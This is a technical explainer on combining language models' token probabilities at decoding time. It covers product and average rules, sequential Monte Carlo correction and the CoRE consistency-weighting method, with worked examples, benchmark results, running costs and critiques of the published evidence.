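Merging probabilities token by token gives different results from merging the probabilities of whole answers, whether the rule is an average or a product. Chan and colleagues showed this for the product with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Multiplying the probabilities under the two prompts should favor physicists who are also authors. They generated 200 completions and scored each one in two ways. The first score multiplied the probabilities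 token by token and rescaled them to add up to 1 at every step. The second multiplied the two probabilities of the whole completion and rescaled only once, across the 200 completions.

As a check, they prompted GPT-2 directly with "My favorite physicist and author is". The probabilities under this prompt had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-string scores and 0.090 with the token-by-token scores, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to phrases such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan".

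Rescaling at every step causes the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both prompts begin with "Carl" with probability 0.2 and with "a" with probability 0.3. The remaining 0.5 goes to "Albert" under one prompt and "James" under the other, so the product removes it. After "Carl", both prompts continue with "Sagan" with probability 1. After "a", both give "great guy" probability 0.1 and put the other 0.9 on different words.

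| Completion | Product of whole strings, rescaled once | Product by token, rescaled at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan | 0.87 | 0.4 |
| a great guy | 0.13 | 0.6 |

At the first step, the token-by-token method rescales 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6. After "a", the only continuation the prompts share is "great guy", and rescaling turns its 0.1 into 1. This hides that the continuation was unlikely under both prompts, and the ensemble can't go back because it has already written "a".

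### Correcting the product with sequential Monte Carlo

Computing the whole-string product exactly would require a sum over every possible text, and there are infinitely many. Chan and colleagues approximate it with sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that builds many samples in parallel and keeps a running weight for each. The samples, called particles, are here unfinished answers:

1. The program starts *M* particles with no text and equal weights.
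2. It extends each particle by one token, drawn from the rescaled product.
3. It multiplies the particle's weight by the sum that the rescaling divided out. If the members found little to agree on at that step, the sum is small and the particle loses weight.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, the program draws a new set of *M* particles from the old ones, with chances in proportion to their weights, and makes the weights equal again. Promising texts are copied and poor ones tend to disappear.
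5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until all the particles have ended.

In the example, four of ten particles would on average begin with "Carl" and six with "a". The first step multiplies every weight by 0.5, the sum of 0.2 and 0.3. The second multiplies the "Carl" weights by 1 and the "a" weights by 0.1. The four "Carl" particles then have 2.0 of the total weight of 2.3, or 87%, which matches the whole-string product.

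To decide when to redraw, the program computes an effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 10 when ten particles have equal weights and about 5.2 in the example. Chan and colleagues redraw when the effective sample size falls below 90% of *M*, so the program would redraw in this example.

The procedure works for every rule in the family, though for rules other than the product, the weights depend on each member's probability for all the text so far. As the number of particles grows, the result approaches the true whole-string ensemble, but adding particles doesn't remove the veto problem, because the veto is part of that ensemble's distribution.

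### What the experiments found

Chan and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion) on five tasks: writing JSON data to a given template, sorting words alphabetically, writing database queries (the SPIDER benchmark), GSM8K and MMLU. Many of the ensembles combined one model with itself under two different prompts, which avoids having to match vocabularies. Others combined two models after converting them to work on bytes.

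The score is the share of the total weight held by particles with a correct answer, so it measures sampled accuracy. These are the results for two of the tasks, in per cent, with one model under two prompts, equal weights and 10 particles:

| Task and model | Better prompt | Other prompt | Minimum | Product | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, Qwen | 95.6 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
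| JSON, Phi | 83.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 81.3 | 79.3 |
| JSON, Llama | 86.3 | 84.3 | 88.9 | 88.5 | 85.1 | 83.7 |
| Sorting, Qwen | 13.9 | 5.8 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| Sorting, Phi | 27.7 | 24.3 | 28.2 | 27.6 | 26.5 | 25.4 |
| Sorting, Llama | 38.6 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 40.9 | 37.4 | 34.7 |

The averages behave as the proof predicts and score close to the midpoint of the two prompts. For Qwen's word sorting, the midpoint of 13.9 and 5.8 is 9.85, and the average scored 9.8. The minimum beat the better prompt in every row and the product in all but one, although several of these gains are too small to distinguish from chance. The clearest gains are Phi's on JSON and Llama's on word sorting. The minimum was usually a little ahead of the product even though it lies outside the range that Razafindralambo and colleagues proved safe, since a rule without a guarantee can still do well on average.

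Two prompts for one model are a mild test of the veto problem, since the same model is unlikely to give an answer a high probability under one prompt and a very low one under the other. Pairs of different models gave mixed results. On word sorting, Phi and Llama together reached 41.1 per cent with the best rule, against 27.7 and 38.6 per cent respectively when each used the same prompt alone. On JSON, the best pair, Qwen and Phi, was a negative ensemble, reaching 92.6 per cent against 95.6 for Qwen alone.

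Rules that demand agreement helped on every task except MMLU, but not for every model. Combining prompts lowered Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K from 84.8 per cent to between 77 and 79, and did not help Phi on SPIDER. The gains came mainly from questions that both prompts answered correctly some of the time. There was little to add if one prompt already succeeded, and no right answer to agree on if both failed. Qwen's prompts tended either to succeed or to fail outright, which may be why it gained less than Llama. Using three or more prompts raised accuracy further for Llama and Phi, but lowered it for Qwen on word sorting and SPIDER.

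The byte-level ensembles beat UniTE and GaC, which both average, but that comparison does not isolate the effect of the merging rule. A cleaner test is to merge one model's predictions under two prompts token by token, without particles. For Llama, the best rule scored 88.6 per cent on JSON, against 83.4 for averaging, and 45.0 per cent on word sorting, against 41.2. This is suggestive evidence at most, because the margins of error are between about 3 and 6.5 points and choosing the best rule after seeing the results biases the comparison in its favour.

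The particles' contribution is less clear. With 10 of them, Llama's best scores were 88.9 on JSON and 42.3 on word sorting, so they made no clear difference to accuracy on either task. Across all the questions, closer approximations of the whole-string product tended to have higher accuracy, but the correlations were weak, from 0.03 to 0.31 depending on the model and the task. For the average, the correlations were about zero, as expected, since the exact version of that rule only matches the members' average accuracy. Turning off the redrawing of particles changed accuracy by less than a point, which suggests that any benefit comes mostly from the weights.

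All these models are small by current standards, and none was trained specifically for long reasoning. Chan and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for reasoning models or larger models, and they did not test open-ended writing.

### What the correction costs

Running times make the method hard to justify for everyday use. For the JSON task, Chan and colleagues measured these average times per question, in seconds:

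| Method | Llama | Phi | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 0.76 | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| Merging by token, no particles | 2.34 | 3.84 | 2.96 |
| Tokens, 10 particles | 15.24 | 23.27 | 18.89 |
| Tokens, 25 particles | 32.88 | 59.90 | 45.64 |
| Tokens, 75 particles | 104.30 | 167.59 | 124.50 |
| Bytes, 10 particles | 63.45 | 166.76 | 47.52 |

Ten particles take 16 to 24 times as long as a single model, and converting to bytes raises this to between 60 and 117 times. Running the particles in parallel and optimizing the byte conversion could reduce some of that time. But ten byte-level particles currently take as long as generating about 80 answers with Llama alone and choosing among them by vote, so the method should be compared with that vote.

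### Which rule to use

The product without particles is a reasonable first choice when the members share a tokenizer, are about equally good and tend to make different mistakes. It takes no more computation than averaging and can remove errors that only one member makes. Averaging is safer when the alignment is doubtful or when one member may be confidently wrong. With averaging, greedy decoding or a vote avoids the limit on sampled accuracy. There is little reason to use the maximum, which was the worst of the four rules in every row of the results table above.

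A value of $\tau$ between 0 and 1 is a compromise between the product and the average. At 0.5, the right answer gets 0.57 in the first worked example, compared with 0.4 under averaging. In the veto example it gets 0.43, still above the shared error's 0.29. Razafindralambo and colleagues found the best values in or near this range when they combined image classifiers and text sentiment classifiers, but Chan and colleagues tested no intermediate value on language generation. A few hundred trial questions would be enough to find out whether an intermediate value helps a given set of models by more than a few points.

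## Giving less weight to tokens and models that disagree

CoRE takes a weighted average of the models' probabilities, but it recomputes the weights at every token according to how well those probabilities agree. Zeng and colleagues designed it as an addition to alignment methods such as MinED, GaC, UniTE and EVA. It needs no training and no extra runs of the models, only arithmetic on probabilities they have already computed. Because it needs those probabilities, it doesn't work with commercial models that return only text.

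### The procedure

With *N* assistants, the program takes these steps for every token it writes:

1. It translates each assistant's distribution into the main model's vocabulary, which gives $\tilde{p}_i$.
2. It averages all the distributions with equal weights. The result is the reference distribution:
$$p^*(v) = \frac{1}{N+1}\left(p_{\text{main}}(v) + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{p}_i(v)\right)$$
3. For each assistant and each token *v* in the vocabulary, it computes the gap between the assistant's probability and the reference, $\delta_i(v) = |\tilde{p}_i(v) - p^*(v)|$.
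4. It turns each gap into a token consistency, which is 1 when there is no gap and falls as the gap grows. The standard setting of $\sigma$ (sigma) is 0.5:
$$s_i(v) = \exp\left(-\delta_i(v)/\sigma\right)$$
5. It computes each model's model consistency, which is its summed token consistency divided by its entropy. The main model gets one too, based on its own gaps from the reference:
$$M_i = \frac{\sum_v s_i(v)}{H(\tilde{p}_i)}$$
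6. It divides these values by their total, so that the resulting weights *w* add up to 1. If the main model's weight comes out below 0.5, the program raises it to 0.5.
7. It merges the distributions:
$$p_{\text{ens}}(v) = w_{\text{main}}\,p_{\text{main}}(v) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,s_i(v)\,\tilde{p}_i(v)$$

The minimum weight of 0.5 changes the method's behavior considerably, but it appears only among the experimental settings in the paper's appendix.

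Token consistency filters the assistants' probabilities but not the main model's. Zeng and colleagues explain that wrong matches arise only when the program translates an assistant's tokens, and the main model's tokens need no translation.

The exponential function in step 4 is one of three that they tried. The others are a power function, $\alpha(1-\delta)^{\beta}$, and a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here falls from higher to lower values, $1 - 1/(1+e^{-\gamma(\delta-0.5)})$. With $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ all set to 1, as in the paper, the three functions give these values:

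| Gap | Exponential | Power | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.38 |

At this setting, the sigmoid treats small and large gaps almost the same. It removes 38% of an assistant's probability even where the models agree perfectly, so it mostly reduces assistants' weight regardless of agreement.

The paper calls the exponential version an RBF kernel, which can mislead programmers because the RBF functions in most software libraries square the distance. Squaring makes the penalty much milder for gaps of this size.

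### A worked example

The numbers below are invented but based on the "epinephrine" error, in which the alignment mapped the assistant's "rine" to "_r" instead of the correct token, "r". A, B, C and D are other tokens.

| Token | Main model | Assistant after faulty mapping | Reference | Gap | Token consistency | Assistant after filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.61 | 0.030 |
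| _r | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.425 | 0.43 | 0.385 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.95 | 0.048 |
| B, C, D (each) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.90 | 0 |

The outcome depends on what the program does with the filtered values:

| Method | Weights (main, assistant) | Score of "r" | Score of "_r" | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.475 | _r |
| Filter on the assistant, equal weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.217 | r |
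| Filter on both models, equal weights | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.203 | _r |
| Filter on the assistant, weights from model consistency | 0.22, 0.78 | 0.145 | 0.311 | _r |
| The same, with the main model raised to 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.290 | 0.217 | r |

In this example, with equal weights, filtering only the assistant model corrects the error by cutting its 0.90 for "_r" to less than half. Filtering both models fails because it also lowers the main model's 0.55 for "r".

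The weights from model consistency undo the correction. The main model spreads its probability over six tokens and has an entropy of 2.02 bits, while the assistant has only 0.57 bits, so the assistant receives 78% of the weight. The faulty mapping turns the assistant's confidence in "rine" into confidence in "_r". With the formula alone, a confident assistant with a wrong match can therefore cancel the filter's effect. Raising the main model's weight to 0.5 prevents this here.

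When the program raises the main model's weight, it also has to lower the assistant's to 0.5. If the assistant's weight stayed at 0.78, "_r" would win again, 0.325 to 0.299.

### The observations behind the design

Zeng and colleagues based CoRE on measurements of how models behave when an alignment or an answer is wrong. They compared the gaps of correctly and wrongly matched tokens on 100 random questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. Most correct matches had small gaps, and large gaps were more common among wrong matches.

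For the model weights, they used PIQA, a set of 1,838 questions about everyday physical tasks, each with two possible solutions. Correct answers had lower entropy and higher summed token consistency. In a further test, model consistency, which is the summed token consistency divided by the entropy, was also higher for correct answers.

The p-values range from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to 10⁻²²², so chance cannot explain these differences. But the p-values don't show how large the differences are, because with enough data even a small difference produces a tiny p-value.

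The first observation, that wrong matches tend to have large gaps, also supports the filter only indirectly, because the filter assumes that large gaps tend to come from wrong matches. Suppose that 5% of matches are wrong, and that a large gap occurs for 60% of the wrong matches and 10% of the correct ones. Only 24% of the large gaps would then come from wrong matches. In the other 76%, the models would really disagree, and the assistant would sometimes be right.

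The evidence on entropy comes from PIQA, where an answer is a single character that names one of two solutions. High entropy there means that the model gives both solutions similar probabilities. In a longer answer, it may just mean that there are several good ways to begin a sentence. Another reason for caution is that the model in Wang and colleagues' work on self-consistency assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems.

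### With two models, the filter favors the main model

With one assistant, the reference lies exactly halfway between the two models, so the gap is half the difference between them:

$$\delta(v) = \left|\tilde{p}(v) - \frac{p_{\text{main}}(v)+\tilde{p}(v)}{2}\right| = \frac{|\tilde{p}(v)-p_{\text{main}}(v)|}{2}$$

The main model is equally far from the reference on the other side, so the gap measures how much the models disagree but doesn't indicate which one is wrong.

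Suppose the tokens in the worked example are instead answers to a question about the capital of Australia, and the alignment is perfect. The main model gives Sydney 0.55 and Canberra 0.05, while the assistant gives Sydney 0.05 and Canberra 0.90. The arithmetic is the same, so CoRE outputs "Sydney", whereas plain averaging would output "Canberra".

The filter favors the main model. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so the gap is at most 0.5 and the strongest penalty is a factor of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. If both weights are 0.5 and the main model gives a rival token zero probability, the assistant can raise that token's score to at most half of 0.37. Any token to which the main model gives a probability above 0.37 therefore wins, however confident the assistant is in the rival.

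The assistant has the best chance of overruling the main model when the main model puts all its remaining probability on the assistant's choice. If the main model gives its own choice a probability *m*, it still wins as long as

$$m > (1-m) + e^{-m}$$

which holds for *m* above about 0.74. Under plain averaging with equal weights, a fully confident assistant could overrule the main model in this situation at any *m* below 1. A two-model version of CoRE is thus close to the main model with a second opinion for tokens about which it is unsure.

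Between 0.37 and 0.74, the outcome depends on how the main model spreads its remaining probability. The earlier toy example of plain averaging, in which the main model gave Canberra 0.6, is in this range. CoRE still chooses "Sydney" in that example, by 0.385 to 0.367, because the disagreement is too small to bring a strong penalty.

The filter can't fix GaC's split vote between "Canberra" and "Can" either. It lowers the score of the assistant's "Can" because the models disagree on it, while "Sydney", on which they agree, keeps its full score of 0.4 and is chosen.

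### With three or more models, the majority sets the reference

A third model makes it possible to tell which one disagrees, because the reference moves toward the two that agree. The largest possible gap also grows, to $N/(N+1)$. The strongest penalty is a factor of 0.26 with three models and 0.20 with five.

Giving less weight to disagreement helps only if the majority is right. Suppose the worked example gains a second assistant that gives "r" 0.90 and "_r" nothing. The first assistant's token consistency for "_r" drops from 0.43 to 0.31, so the filter works better. If the second assistant instead has the same tokenizer as the first, it probably has the same faulty match. When both assistants give "_r" 0.90, their token consistency for it rises to 0.57. "r" still wins because the main model has a guaranteed weight of 0.5, but only by 0.293 to 0.280. With equal weights for all three models,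 "_r" would win by 0.357 to 0.207. Using assistants with different tokenizers therefore makes alignment errors easier to detect.

### The model weight is almost entirely inverse entropy

Model consistency is meant to combine agreement with confidence. In practice, agreement hardly affects it.

With two models, it has no effect at all. Both models have the same gap at every token, so their summed token consistencies are equal and cancel out when the program computes the weights. Before the minimum of 0.5 applies, the main model's weight is

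$$w_{\text{main}} = \frac{H(\tilde{p})}{H(p_{\text{main}})+H(\tilde{p})}$$

With more models the sums can differ, but only slightly. Since $1-e^{-x}$ is never more than *x*, and since the absolute differences between two distributions add up to at most 2, a vocabulary of *V* tokens gives

$$V - \sum_v s_i(v) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_v \delta_i(v) \;\le\; \frac{2}{\sigma} = 4$$

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the sum of a model's token consistencies always lies between 31,996 and 32,000, so even total disagreement changes it by no more than 0.0125%. The thousands of tokens that no model considers likely all have a consistency close to 1, and they far outnumber the tokens on which the models differ.

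For example, suppose two models give three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while a third gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The three distributions have the same entropy. If the sum covers only these three tokens, the weights are 36%, 36% and 28%, so the model that disagrees counts for less. If it covers all 32,000 tokens, each weight is 33.3%.

Ignoring agreement wastes useful information. On PIQA, summed token consistency had a far smaller p-value than entropy, which suggests that agreement separated right from wrong answers at least as well as confidence did.

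How much this matters depends on which tokens the program includes in the sum. The published formula sums over the main model's whole vocabulary, but the alignment method may shorten the list. With UniTE, which Yao (2025) introduced in *Determine-Then-Ensemble*, three models and *k* = 10 leave at most 30 tokens, so a difference of up to 4 becomes noticeable. Anyone using CoRE's released code should check which tokens it sums over. Restricting the sum to each model's most probable tokens would be an easy way to make agreement noticeably affect the weights.

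### Relying on entropy

Other methods also give confident models more weight. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) presents one for models that process both images and text. It sorts the models by entropy and adds them to the ensemble one at a time, each time trying a range of weights and keeping the one that gives the merged distribution the lowest entropy. The method merges the models' raw scores, which amounts to taking a weighted product of their probabilities, so the merged entropy can be lower than that of any member. If it averaged the probabilities instead, the merged entropy could never be lower than that of the most confident model, so the search would give that model all the weight.

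CoRE's minimum weight for the main model limits the damage that a confident but wrong assistant can do. With two models, this minimum means that the main model gains weight when its entropy is lower (when it is more confident), but the assistant never gets more than half. With several assistants, entropy also determines how the remaining weight is split among them.

Entropy can change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. In the toy case, lowering the main model's temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy of its distribution from 1.30 to 0.86 bits. This would raise its model consistency by about half, even though its ranking of the cities stays the same. All members should therefore run at the same temperature when the program computes the weights, although some models will still tend to be more confident than others regardless of what they know.

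Translation can also lower entropy. An assistant that gives "Canberra" and "Canada" a probability of 0.5 each has an entropy of 1 bit. If UniTE assigns both to the prefix "Can", the entropy falls to zero. Combining several tokens into one never raises entropy, so an assistant may look more confident after translation than it was.

The formula also fails when the entropy is zero, because it divides by the entropy. Values close to zero are nearly as bad. A model that gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01 has an entropy of 0.081 bits. If the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001, the entropy is 0.011 bits, which makes the model's consistency seven times higher even though the change in probabilities hardly matters. The published formula has no safeguard against this, so a program needs to add one. For instance, adding 0.1 bits to every entropy would reduce the factor of seven to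 1.6.

### Rescaling before sampling

CoRE's weights add up to 1, but the filter then removes part of the assistants' probability. In the worked example, the merged scores add up to 0.73. The program has to divide each merged score by this sum before it samples or applies any rule that keeps only the most probable tokens up to a set share of the total probability.

Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, so greedy decoding works without it. Sampling benefits less from the filter than greedy decoding. After rescaling, "r" has a probability of 0.40. The probability of "_r" falls from 0.475 under plain averaging to 0.30, so sampling would still write the broken word in about three runs out of ten.

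### Choosing sigma

A small $\sigma$ makes the filter strict and a large one makes it lenient. At a very large $\sigma$ it has no effect, and near zero an assistant counts only where its probability matches the reference almost exactly. In the worked example, with equal weights, three settings give these results:

| $\sigma$ | Strongest possible penalty with two models | Score of "r" | Score of "_r" |
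|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.284 | 0.107 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.290 | 0.217 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.294 | 0.319 |

Zeng and colleagues recommend a small $\sigma$ when the assistants are weak and a larger one when all the members are strong and their differences are worth keeping. They also report that the exact value matters little within a broad range.

Setting $\sigma$ far below 0.5 has another drawback. With two models, an assistant can then contribute less to a token by being more confident about it. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the main model gives the token zero probability. An assistant that gives it 0.5 contributes 0.18 after the filter, but one that gives it 0.9 contributes only 0.15. This can't happen with two models if $\sigma$ is 0.5 or above. With three models, $\sigma$ must be at least about 0.67 to rule it out, although the effect is still small at the standard setting of 0.5.

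A reasonable approach is to start at 0.5, try 0.25 if the alignment is crude or the assistant is much weaker, and try 1 if the tokenizers mostly agree and the members are about equally good. For the power function, a higher $\beta$ makes the filter stricter. According to the paper, a higher $\alpha$ does too, but $\alpha$ multiplies every token consistency equally and cancels out of the model weights, so raising it only increases the assistants' influence.

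### Choosing the main model

The choice of main model matters more in CoRE than in plain averaging, because both the filter and the minimum weight favor it. This is another reason to choose the main model by accuracy on the intended task, and to use vocabulary size only to decide between models of similar accuracy. If two candidates are close, it is worth testing each as the main model on a few hundred questions.

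A main model's confidence when it is wrong matters as well as its accuracy. A single assistant with equal weight can't overrule a main model that gives its chosen token a probability above about 0.74, so a main model that is often this confident when wrong leaves the assistant few errors to correct. Counting how often each candidate gives a wrong token a probability above that level on the trial questions shows how common such errors are.

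If an assistant has the same tokenizer as the main model, its probabilities need no translation, so wrong token matches can't distort them. The main model is exempt from the filter for the same reason. Setting the assistant's token consistency to 1 in the merging step is therefore worth testing, since the filter would otherwise penalize only real differences between the models' predictions.

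## What the tests of CoRE found

Zeng and colleagues tested CoRE with five open models: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Mistral, InternLM2.5 and OpenChat 3.5 (about 7 billion each), and Qwen2.5 (3 billion). They ran each model alone on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they then combined the best two models and the best three, aligning the vocabularies with each of four methods (MinED, UniTE, GaC and EVA). They scored the resulting 48 ensembles with plain averaging and with CoRE.

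| Benchmark | Task | Best model | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics with written reasoning | InternLM, 82.69 | OpenChat, 76.35 | Llama, 74.91 |
| PIQA | Choosing between two solutions to an everyday physical task | InternLM, 86.91 | Qwen, 80.03 | Llama, 76.10 |
| SAMSum | Summarizing chat conversations | OpenChat, 50.05 | Mistral, 44.80 | Qwen, 43.77 |
| TriviaQA | Short answers to trivia questions | OpenChat, 72.13 | InternLM, 63.23 | Llama, 63.08 |
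| Natural Questions (NQ) | Short answers to Google queries | OpenChat, 28.92 | InternLM, 26.62 | Llama, 22.13 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from academic subjects | InternLM, 71.27 | Qwen, 64.80 | Llama, 63.49 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on SAMSum, where ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with one written by a person. On TriviaQA and NQ, an answer must match the expected one exactly, so a single broken word makes it wrong.

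On every benchmark except NQ, the best model leads the second by more than five points. This is a hard setting for plain averaging.

### Larger gains for worse ensembles

These are the average scores over the six benchmarks:

| Alignment | Two models, plain | Two models, CoRE | Gain | Three models, plain | Three models, CoRE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinED | 61.62 | 64.64 | +3.02 | 59.11 | 65.51 | +6.40 |
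| UniTE | 63.78 | 65.09 | +1.31 | 63.00 | 65.72 | +2.72 |
| GaC | 64.40 | 65.04 | +0.64 | 64.22 | 65.80 | +1.58 |
| EVA | 65.36 | 65.65 | +0.29 | 65.24 | 65.75 | +0.51 |

CoRE added more when the plain ensemble was worse. With three models, the average scores of the plain ensembles differed by more than six points between MinED and EVA, but with CoRE all four alignment methods were within 0.3 points of each other. The largest gain was 13.22 points, for three models aligned with MinED on TriviaQA, where plain averaging had scored 12.50 points below the best model in the ensemble.

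CoRE seems mainly to recover performance lost by combining the models. The 37 ensembles that did not beat their best member without CoRE gained 2.6 points on average, while the 11 that already beat it gained only 0.2. CoRE lowered three scores, all with EVA, by at most 0.47 points.

Replacing MinED with a better alignment, EVA, raises the average by 3.74 points for two models and 6.13 for three, even without CoRE. That is about as much as adding CoRE to MinED raises it. Someone who already uses EVA therefore has little to gain from CoRE on these tasks.

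The damage from a given alignment method also varies a lot between experiments. In the CoRE tests, two models aligned with MinED scored 79.51 per cent on GSM8K, only about three points below the better model alone. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the loss was about 35 points.

### Compared with the best single model

An ensemble is of little use if one of its members does better alone. Plain averaging beat the best single model in 11 of the 48 ensembles, and CoRE did so in 28. The difference of 17 matches the number of negative ensembles that Zeng and colleagues report repairing. The other 20 ensembles still fell short of the best single model: all eight on MMLU, seven of the eight on SAMSum, three on PIQA and two on GSM8K.

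TriviaQA and MMLU show the two extremes. The best single model scored 72.13 on TriviaQA and 71.27 on MMLU.

| Alignment | Models | TriviaQA, plain | TriviaQA, CoRE | MMLU, plain | MMLU, CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinED | 2 | 67.50 | 72.17 | 68.38 | 68.42 |
| MinED | 3 | 59.63 | 72.85 | 66.66 | 69.77 |
| UniTE | 2 | 70.93 | 73.41 | 68.61 | 68.63 |
| UniTE | 3 | 64.90 | 73.61 | 69.56 | 69.91 |
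| GaC | 2 | 73.67 | 73.72 | 68.61 | 68.63 |
| GaC | 3 | 71.07 | 73.97 | 69.56 | 69.96 |
| EVA | 2 | 73.47 | 73.13 | 70.62 | 70.62 |
| EVA | 3 | 73.02 | 73.23 | 71.07 | 70.91 |

Even where CoRE beat the best single model, the margins were small. The largest was 1.84 points, for three models aligned with GaC on TriviaQA, and only 12 of the 28 margins were at least one point. The smallest was 0.02 points on GSM8K, less than the value of one question on the 1,319-question benchmark. Many of these margins are small enough to be sampling error.

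Using the best single model for each benchmark would give an average of 65.33. The three-model ensembles with CoRE average between 65.51 and 65.80, a gain of less than half a point for roughly three times the computation. Zeng and colleagues chose the members of each ensemble using knowledge of which model is best for a task, so both approaches depend on information that users do not always have.

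CoRE beat the best single model in 17 of the 24 three-model ensembles, but in only 11 of the 24 pairs. This fits the fact that the filter can't identify which model is wrong when there are only two.

The failure on MMLU is probably due to the answers being single letters. These are tokens in practically every vocabulary, so CoRE has few wrong matches to filter out. Most of what remains is probably real disagreement between InternLM and models that score six or more points lower. An ensemble can do better on MMLU when its members are about equally good. In *When to Ensemble* (Yun, Ki and colleagues, 2025), plain UniTE scored 69.36 per cent by combining two models that scored 68.86 and 67.52 per cent when they answered directly.

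The MMLU results for pairs are still puzzling. CoRE changed them by at most 0.04 points, and with EVA the scores on MMLU and PIQA did not change at all. According to the formulas, when the main model gives its answer a probability above about 0.74, that answer should be chosen over the answer of any single assistant of equal weight. The pairs' MMLU scores should therefore have moved toward InternLM's own score of 71.27 when it was the main model, and down toward 64.80 when Qwen was. Either the main model seldom gave its answer such a high probability when the two models disagreed, or the filter did not act on these answers as the formulas describe.

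On SAMSum, CoRE brought large gains, but most of the ensembles, seven in all, still scored slightly below OpenChat, by 0.28 to 0.80 points.

### Disturbed alignments and noisy probabilities

Zeng and colleagues also introduced faults on purpose. In one test, they disturbed 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the rows of the alignment matrix. In another, they added Gaussian noise, random errors that follow a bell curve, to the token probabilities, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.20. The table gives the average loss between no fault and the strongest one:

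| Fault | Plain averaging | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of alignment rows disturbed | 4.25 points | 0.38 points |
| Noise with a standard deviation of 0.20 | 2.60 points | 0.49 points |

The alignment test is the more convincing of the two because it imitates a fault that real alignments have. It also suits the filter, since a disturbed row usually moves a confident prediction to a token to which the main model gives a very low probability.

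However, real errors are less evenly spread. In most tasks, checks of EVA's matches found few errors among the tokens that models rank first, but they found more in mathematical text, where a wrong symbol does more harm. The effect of an alignment with 5% wrong matches could therefore range from harmless to ruinous, depending on the task. Two assistants with the same tokenizer may also share a wrong match, which pulls the reference toward the error.

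The noise test is harder to interpret because the result depends on which tokens receive the noise. If every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 received independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.20, the largest error would typically be about 0.8. Some random token would then look like a confident prediction at almost every step, and plain averaging would probably lose far more than 2.60 points. The noise must have been more limited, perhaps to each model's most likely tokens. Anyone repeating the test would need to specify which tokens receive noise.

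### Weak members and larger ensembles

Zeng and colleagues also paired the best model with the worst, which on both NQ and TriviaQA were OpenChat and Qwen. Alone, Qwen scored only 12.96 per cent on NQ and 43.50 per cent on TriviaQA. Including Qwen hurt the results of MinED, UniTE and GaC most, and CoRE raised their scores by an average of 5.66 points on NQ and 9.42 on TriviaQA. With CoRE, all the alignment methods had similar scores.

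These gains are relative to an equal-weight average. If the weak member is known in advance, leaving it out is simpler and saves computation. CoRE's protection is more useful when a member is good on most questions but poor on some that nobody can identify beforehand. The test doesn't cover that case directly, since Qwen was the weakest model on both benchmarks.

Zeng and colleagues tested larger ensembles on TriviaQA. Plain averaging often got worse as they added models, while CoRE stayed above the best single model at every size. But a third model raised CoRE's score by just 0.10 to 0.68 points over two models, and required about 50% more computation. On NQ, the third model lowered CoRE's score by 0.22 to 0.45 points with all four alignment methods.

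The third model helped more on other tasks. On GSM8K it raised CoRE's score by about 1.0 to 1.5 points with every alignment except EVA, and plain averaging improved too. One possible reason is that only the final number counts on GSM8K, so an awkward word in the reasoning may not affect the score, whereas a broken word in a TriviaQA answer makes it wrong.

### Which parts of CoRE matter

On NQ and TriviaQA, Zeng and colleagues compared the full method with each of its two parts alone and with plain averaging. The full method did best and plain averaging did worst. The token filter alone did better than the model weights alone, so the filter contributes more.

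Zeng and colleagues also removed entropy from the model weights, which lowered scores by 0.27 to 1.28 points, most for UniTE. Scores still stayed above those of plain averaging, which they see as support for the consistency part of the weights. That conclusion doesn't follow if the program sums over the whole vocabulary. In that case, the sums of token consistency are almost identical for all models, so removing entropy leaves nearly equal weights, apart from the half guaranteed to the main model. The remaining gain must then come mostly from the token filter and that guarantee.

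In another experiment, applying the filter to the main model as well as the assistants lowered scores by as much as 1.78 points on PIQA with GaC and 1.66 on NQ with EVA. Zeng and colleagues conclude that inconsistencies come mainly from translating the assistants' tokens. But PIQA answers are single characters, and GaC only matches tokens with identical text, so wrong matches can hardly account for a difference of 1.78 points. Exempting the main model more likely helps because it gives that model more influence.

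The comparison of the three filter functions on SAMSum supports this reading. The power function gained 2.76 points on average, the exponential 2.35 and the sigmoid 2.06. The sigmoid achieved 88% of the exponential's gain even though, at the setting used, it barely distinguishes agreement from disagreement. With two models weighted 0.5 each, it is almost the same as a weighted average that gives the main model a fixed weight of 0.62 to 0.67.

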